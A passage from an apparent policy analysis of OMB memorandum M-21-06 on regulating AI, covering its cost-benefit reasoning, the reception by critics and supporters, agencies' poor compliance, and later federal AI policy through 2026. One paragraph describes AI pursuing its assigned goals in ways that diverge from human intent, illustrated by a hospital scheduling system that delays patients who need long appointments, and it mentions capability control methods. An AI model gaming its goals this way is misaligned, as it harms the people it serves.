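| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 700 (7%) |

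The software makes 300 fewer errors overall but 100 more in group B. OMB told agencies that if an AI application lessens the risk that would exist without it, any relevant rules "presumably should permit" it. If the regulator counts all patients together, it should therefore allow the software. But OMB did not say whether to count everyone together or each group separately, and the software raises the risk for patients in group B by half.

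Looking only at the total also misses a better option. If hospitals used the software for group A and clinicians for group B, there would be 400 errors in group A and 200 in group B, or 600 in all. Appendix A tells agencies to compare alternatives, so the regulator should consider this one as well as approving or rejecting the software outright. It may not be practical, and sorting patients by race or sex could be illegal.

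OMB also asked agencies to consider whether AI changes the type of error made. Suppose the 400 errors avoided in group A are all false alarms and the 100 extra errors in group B are all missed cases. If a missed case does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, the software does more harm than the clinicians even though it makes fewer mistakes.

On fairness, the regulator has to consider whether the software's outcomes are less discriminatory than those of existing practice. Here they are more discriminatory, because the clinicians were equally accurate for both groups. If the clinicians had been wrong about 20 percent of group B, the software would have reduced errors for both groups, although a gap would have remained. OMB set no limit on how large a gap an agency could accept, and it did not rank fairness against total errors. Anti-discrimination law, where it applies, limits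 what the agency can allow regardless of the memorandum.

Under OMB's tiered approach, agencies match the strictness of regulation to the risk. For lower-risk uses, they could rely on disclosure or consumer education, or do nothing. For higher-risk uses, they should consider the effect on individuals, whether there is a backup, and how someone would detect and correct errors. The diagnostic software belongs in the higher tier because a wrong diagnosis can kill. The regulator could reasonably require separate test results for each group, a clinician's review of the software's findings for group B, and monitoring after release. It might not need a new rule to do this, because the Food and Drug Administration already regulates medical devices.

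The memorandum thus points toward approval with conditions in this case, but two careful regulators could set quite different conditions, and one might refuse approval until the company fixed the software.

### Precaution, state laws and misdirected goals

M-21-06 accepts that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations that address specific and identifiable risks" could help American companies compete, but in the same sentence it tells agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". FedScoop's headline, *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies*, quoted only the warning. OMB also wrote that rules that reduce accidents can build public trust, and that agencies may need rules to protect privacy.

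Read literally, the warning rules out very little, as did Kratsios's objection in Paris to "onerous" rules, so its effect would depend on how OIRA's reviewers interpreted it. One reviewer might accept a requirement to test hiring software for bias as a targeted rule, and another might reject it as precautionary. Law firms emphasized different parts of the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) described the final guidance as reaffirming the light-touch framework, while Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* suggested that it might "pave the way" for targeted regulation.

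OMB also invited agencies to use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws that prevent the emergence of a national market". This refers to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The memorandum could not preempt state laws, because an agency needs authority from Congress to do that. Agencies were to consider not acting where a uniform national standard was not "essential". The Chamber asked OMB to define "essential", but OMB did not.

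The invitation is in some tension with light-touch regulation, because an agency usually has to write a federal rule to override a state one. If it does not regulate, the states' rules generally stand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *White House AI Principles a Boon for American Innovation* (2020) welcomed the passage anyway, arguing that California's privacy law had become an onerous national norm. Such a norm burdens companies that operate nationwide, but states can also try out rules and produce evidence that federal regulators could use.

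In Appendix A, Vought wrote that when people hand decisions to AI, its pursuit of the goals it has been given "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and cause unintended harm. For example, a hospital might tell a scheduling system to shorten average waiting times, and the system might do so by putting off the patients who need the longest appointments. AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem.

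The passage was already in the January draft. OMB reasoned that handing decisions to people carries some of the same risks, so existing ways of managing risk would still help. In November it added that AI might place new demands on these approaches. It also suggested that agencies consider "capability control methods" for higher-risk uses, meaning ways of limiting what a system can do when it fails. OMB didn't assign any agency to study the problem, so the warning had little practical effect.

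### The reception

The main criticism came after the final version appeared. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the sector-by-sector approach, the attention to risk and the reliance on NIST's standards work. But it objected to OMB's claim that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". It argued that many do, because AI can spread discrimination systematically, let companies monitor people on a large scale, and make decisions harder for the people affected to understand or challenge. It said that hiring tools, automated vehicles, medical devices that change after approval and software that allocates health care already needed new rules or tougher enforcement.

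Brookings also argued that OMB had turned sensible principles into a checklist that agencies had to complete before they could regulate. OIRA reviews rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, which would include many AI rules, and its small staff might lack the expertise to judge them. This could delay even well-justified rules.

The text supports much of this criticism. OMB told agencies to consider new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary "in light of the foregoing section", which covers encouraging innovation and growth. An agency that decides to do nothing does not have to make a comparable case. The template for agency AI plans in Appendix B likewise has a place to list regulations that inhibit AI, but no heading for harms or for gaps in the law.

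Some readers of the draft had raised related concerns. The Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) at Harvard and researchers from the Berkman Klein Center told OMB that regulation and innovation "are not mutually exclusive". Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator* warned that the guidance could leave officials thinking they had done much to govern AI when they had barely begun.

Supporters had answered during the comment period. Thierer (2020), in *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance*, argued for "permissionless innovation", allowing new technology by default and dealing with problems as they arise. Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, credited this approach with the success of the American internet industry since the 1990s. He argued that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and that agencies already had considerable powers to address specific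 harms. In his view, the guidance discouraged rash action but left "the door open for policy interventions".

Thierer was right that OMB had not forbidden regulation, and the final text was more open to targeted rules than the draft he was defending. His appeal to existing powers, like Kratsios's argument, is weak when harms are hidden. The process he described was also not neutral. In *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Abigail Slater, another sympathetic reader, called the draft a "clear win" for permissionless innovation.

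Some supporters also had doubts about the alternatives to regulation. Thierer warned that agencies could use informal guidance to pressure companies without the public procedures that formal rules require, and proposed a single government database of such documents. The Foundation for American Innovation feared that companies would dominate the writing of voluntary standards, and wanted agencies to hire more technical talent. Google and Brookings also supported giving agencies more resources and in-house expertise, but M-21-06 provided no money or staff for this.

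## What agencies carried out and what later presidents kept, 2021–2026

OMB issued M-21-06 only 64 days before Joe Biden took office, so most of the work it assigned fell to his administration. Agencies with regulatory powers had until mid-May 2021 to submit and publish their AI plans.

The most detailed account of what agencies did is *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a conference paper by three Stanford researchers who first released a white paper version in December 2022. It examines the February 2019 order, Executive Order 13960 on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress told OMB and the government's personnel office to prepare agencies to use AI.

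### What the Stanford study counted

The researchers broke the three texts into 45 instructions. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that officials had carried out each one.

The study's summary and main text give different figures for its main result, the share of requirements that the researchers could verify as implemented. The summary gives "fewer than 40 percent", while the main text gives 11 of 45, "or roughly 27 percent". But 11 of 45 is 24 percent. The main text also counts seven requirements that officials had failed to implement by the deadline and 26 whose status was unclear. That leaves 12, which is 27 percent of 45, so the "11" is almost certainly an error. "Fewer than 40 percent" is true but imprecise, and may come from the 39 percent result for the February 2019 order alone.

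| Source of the requirements | Total | Implemented | Not implemented by deadline | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (February 2019) | 23 | 9 (39%) | 1 (4%) | 13 (57%) |
| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | 16 | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) | 1 (17%) |
| All three | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

*The study gives percentages for each text. The counts are the only whole numbers that fit them and add up to 45.*

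The February 2019 order thus did better than the other two. Agencies had given AI priority in their research budgets, and NIST had delivered its standards plan on time. The researchers also counted late work as implemented. The Select Committee's report on cloud computing was about 16 months late, and OMB was two months late in asking the public about federal data. OMB's draft memorandum on regulation was 150 days late, and the final version was 465 days late (just over 15 months, which the study rounds to 16).

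The "unclear" column is large partly because of the method. For example, the order directed some agencies to "consider" AI a priority when awarding fellowships, which an official could do without publishing anything. The 39 percent figure is therefore a minimum.

A later review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, drew on interviews with officials as well as documents. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Twelve of those agencies still had to finish work required by federal law, policy or guidance, such as describing their regulatory authority over AI and planning how to use it. Some of the gaps that the Stanford researchers found were therefore real, and not just a failure to post documents online.

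### Five plans from 41 agencies

The agency AI plans are a better test because agencies had to publish them. Lawrence and colleagues thought the requirement probably covered 41 agencies. By November 2022, about 18 months after the deadline, 36 of them had published no plan. The five that had published one were the Department of Energy, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Agency for International Development.

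The figure of 41 agencies is an estimate. The order applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and left the Select Committee's leaders to identify them. After M-21-06 appeared, the National Law Review noted that the White House did not seem to have done so. The Stanford researchers asked a committee member and got no answer, so they counted cabinet-level departments and agencies, the Agency for International Development and 19 independent regulators. The independent regulators had the strongest grounds for not following a White House memorandum, but excluding them does not change the result much, since 17 of the other 22 agencies also published nothing.

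The missing agencies included the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. Transportation is the most surprising, because it oversees both aviation and car safety. It still regulated AI without filing a plan. In June 2021 its road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

HHS filed the fullest plan. It listed

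- 11 statutes that directly or indirectly allowed it to regulate AI;
- more than 32 existing collections of AI-related information;
- 12 priority uses of AI;
- 10 regulatory barriers;
- four planned regulatory actions.

HHS had a head start because its Food and Drug Administration already had an action plan for medical devices that use AI. According to GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website*, HHS had also appointed a chief AI officer and wrote its AI playbook partly to meet the requirements of M-21-06.

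The Department of Energy filed the response with the least content. Its *M-21-06* (2021), a notice dated August 15, 2021, three months after the deadline, states that the department "has no information in response" to the memorandum. Lawrence and colleagues found "None" in every section of its form. This may have been accurate, because the department mostly funds research and runs laboratories, and its rules cover matters such as appliance efficiency.

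OMB's form also made it easy to answer "none". OMB asked for statutes that authorized rules "specifically on the development and use of AI applications", and very few American statutes mention AI. EPA (2021) replied that it had no explicit authority of that kind. Agencies that read the question narrowly left out the laws that mattered most. HHS gave a more useful answer by including laws that applied indirectly, since a law against unsafe medical devices covers a device with AI in it even if Congress didn't have AI in mind.

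### Why so few agencies complied

Late guidance is part of the explanation. If OMB had met its deadline, the plans would have been due on February 6, 2020, with almost a year of Trump's term left, and Kratsios and his colleagues could have pressed the agencies that missed the due date. Instead, the plans were due almost four months after Kratsios left.

The change of president is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Biden's officials followed up on another Trump requirement, the annual lists of AI uses under Executive Order 13960. A council of agencies' chief information officers issued instructions in fall 2021 and set a deadline of March 2022. Yet Lawrence and colleagues found that only 17 of 78 agencies had posted a list, counting each agency together with its sub-agencies. Some of the rest may have had no AI to report, a case the instructions did not cover.

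OMB was also late under President Biden. The AI in Government Act required it to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI by October 2021. OMB (2024) cited that act as part of the legal basis for a memorandum issued on March 28, 2024, about 29 months after the deadline.

The Stanford researchers blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. A later comparison helps to separate these causes. In 2024 Biden's OMB required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for complying with its memorandum M-24-10. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), a follow-up from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, found that 86 percent of large agencies had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, and contrasted this with the 12 percent that had published agency AI plans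 under the 2019 order.

The two percentages cover different groups of agencies, so it is fairer to compare only the 24 main departments and agencies. All 24 published compliance plans in 2024, most of them on time. All five of the earlier agency AI plans also came from this group. It is unclear whether all 24 had to file in 2021, and an agency can describe its own use of AI more easily than it can work out its legal powers over everyone else's. ChatGPT had also made AI a much more prominent issue by 2024. But these factors alone don't explain such a large difference.

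Money does not seem to explain it either. Sixty-five percent of agencies had not specifically requested funds for AI in their 2025 budget documents. Nearly all the chief AI officers came from inside the government, and 89 percent of them kept another job. Agencies had gained a named official responsible for the work, and OMB was clearly going to check it. So leadership and clear instructions were probably enough to get a document published. Expertise matters more for its content. Only a third of the agencies that filed compliance plans mentioned safeguards and oversight for generative AI.

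### What became law and what Biden changed

Congress put part of the American AI Initiative into law on January 1, 2021, when it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defense bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI. The act created a National AI Initiative Office within OSTP and an advisory committee, supported the research institutes, and told NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023.

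The act also supplied a workable definition of AI, which the 2019 order had lacked. The wording came almost directly from the OECD's 2019 text: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's January 2025 order both used this definition.

The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges* describes the act as covering "basic study and coordination rather than explicit regulation". Congress made the research side of the 2019 policy permanent but left the regulatory side in a memorandum that any later administration could withdraw.

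Biden did not withdraw it. His main change came on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, which contained 150 requirements. It directed agencies to develop standards for AI safety and security, and it used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Kratsios had wanted evidence before rules, whereas this rule was meant to produce evidence. It also applied to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. Companies did not need a license, and they could still release a model after reporting.

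Officials carried out Biden's order faster than they had Trump's. The White House reported completing 69 requirements that were due within 180 days, and Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of them. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later signed an order to remove "barriers" to AI innovation. In April OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept the chief AI officers and the compliance plans.

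Executive Order 13859 and M-21-06 both appear to remain formally in force. Neither Biden's 2023 order nor Trump's orders of January 2025 revoked the 2019 order. M-21-06 has no expiry date, and OMB's 2025 memoranda replaced separate guidance on the government's own AI. In late 2023, GAO was still telling agencies to finish the regulatory planning. But the documents' formal status means little without enforcement, and agencies that missed the 2021 deadline suffered no obvious consequence.

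In 2022, Congress wrote into law Executive Order 13960's requirement that agencies list their AI uses each year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites the order as one of the reasons agencies must report.

### Kratsios's return and the fight over state laws

The Senate confirmed Kratsios as director of OSTP in March 2025. That July, he and two other officials signed the introduction to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI strategy. The plan is organized around innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

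Much of the July 2025 AI Action Plan continues the earlier policy. It supports research, standards and training, and it directs OMB to work with agencies to find and repeal rules that hold AI back. Agencies were supposed to list such rules in their 2021 plans, but in September 2025 OSTP asked the public to identify them, which suggests that it had no usable list from the earlier effort. Kratsios's view of how to regulate had also changed little. In testimony to a House subcommittee in January 2026, he favored rules written for particular sectors and uses, as he had at the Hudson Institute in 2020.

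M-21-06 had relied on agencies' existing powers to override burdensome state rules. The Action Plan took a new approach, proposing to withhold federal AI funds from states with burdensome AI regulations, though it also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with an order whose aim, as Health Law Advisor's *Governing Health AI Development and Adoption* explains, was to clear the way for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order

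- created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws;
- told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous;
- threatened those states with the loss of some federal broadband money;
- asked two independent regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to consider whether federal standards or existing federal law could override state requirements;
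- told Kratsios and the White House's AI adviser to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

Most of this depends on courts, regulators or Congress. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework that asked Congress to act. The National Law Review summarizes the framework as displacing state activity and "focusing on innovation rather than regulation".

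A single national standard helps companies that would otherwise face dozens of different laws. Under the 2020 approach, a federal rule would usually have replaced the state one, so people would have exchanged one protection for another. But a successful lawsuit or funding threat removes the state's rule whether or not there is a federal rule to replace it. Existing law would still apply, but the agency AI plans were supposed to show what that law covered, and most agencies never wrote a plan.

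Sector-specific rules also suit general-purpose models less well than the drones and diagnostic tools Kratsios liked to cite, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for such a model. The administration has partly recognized this. The Action Plan assigned a center within NIST to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and the 2026 framework asked Congress to ensure that security agencies had the technical capacity for such work. M-21-06, which concentrated on narrow AI, had no comparable provision.

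### From shared principles to rejecting global governance

Kratsios's international position has hardened. In September 2025, he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". His statement does not strictly contradict the 2019 endorsement of the OECD AI Principles, which gave no one control over AI.

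The American view of the organizations themselves changed. The Action Plan lists the OECD, the G7, the UN and the G20 among bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks. American officials had earlier used the OECD and the G7 to promote their own approach, but the plan says too many such efforts have favored "burdensome regulations" or "vague codes of conduct", or have come under Chinese influence. It still supports cooperation among like-minded countries, though its first proposal is that they buy American AI, from chips to applications.

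Exports can spread American influence without the compromises needed to negotiate the OECD text, but a country that buys American chips can still adopt European-style rules for what runs on them.

### Federal policy in December 2026

Federal policy still favors cooperation with AI companies over binding rules, but security has become much more prominent. Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" on June 2, 2026. Another order and an accord with the industry followed on September 29, when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). His task force has to reconcile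 "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) lists three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release. None would override stronger state laws.
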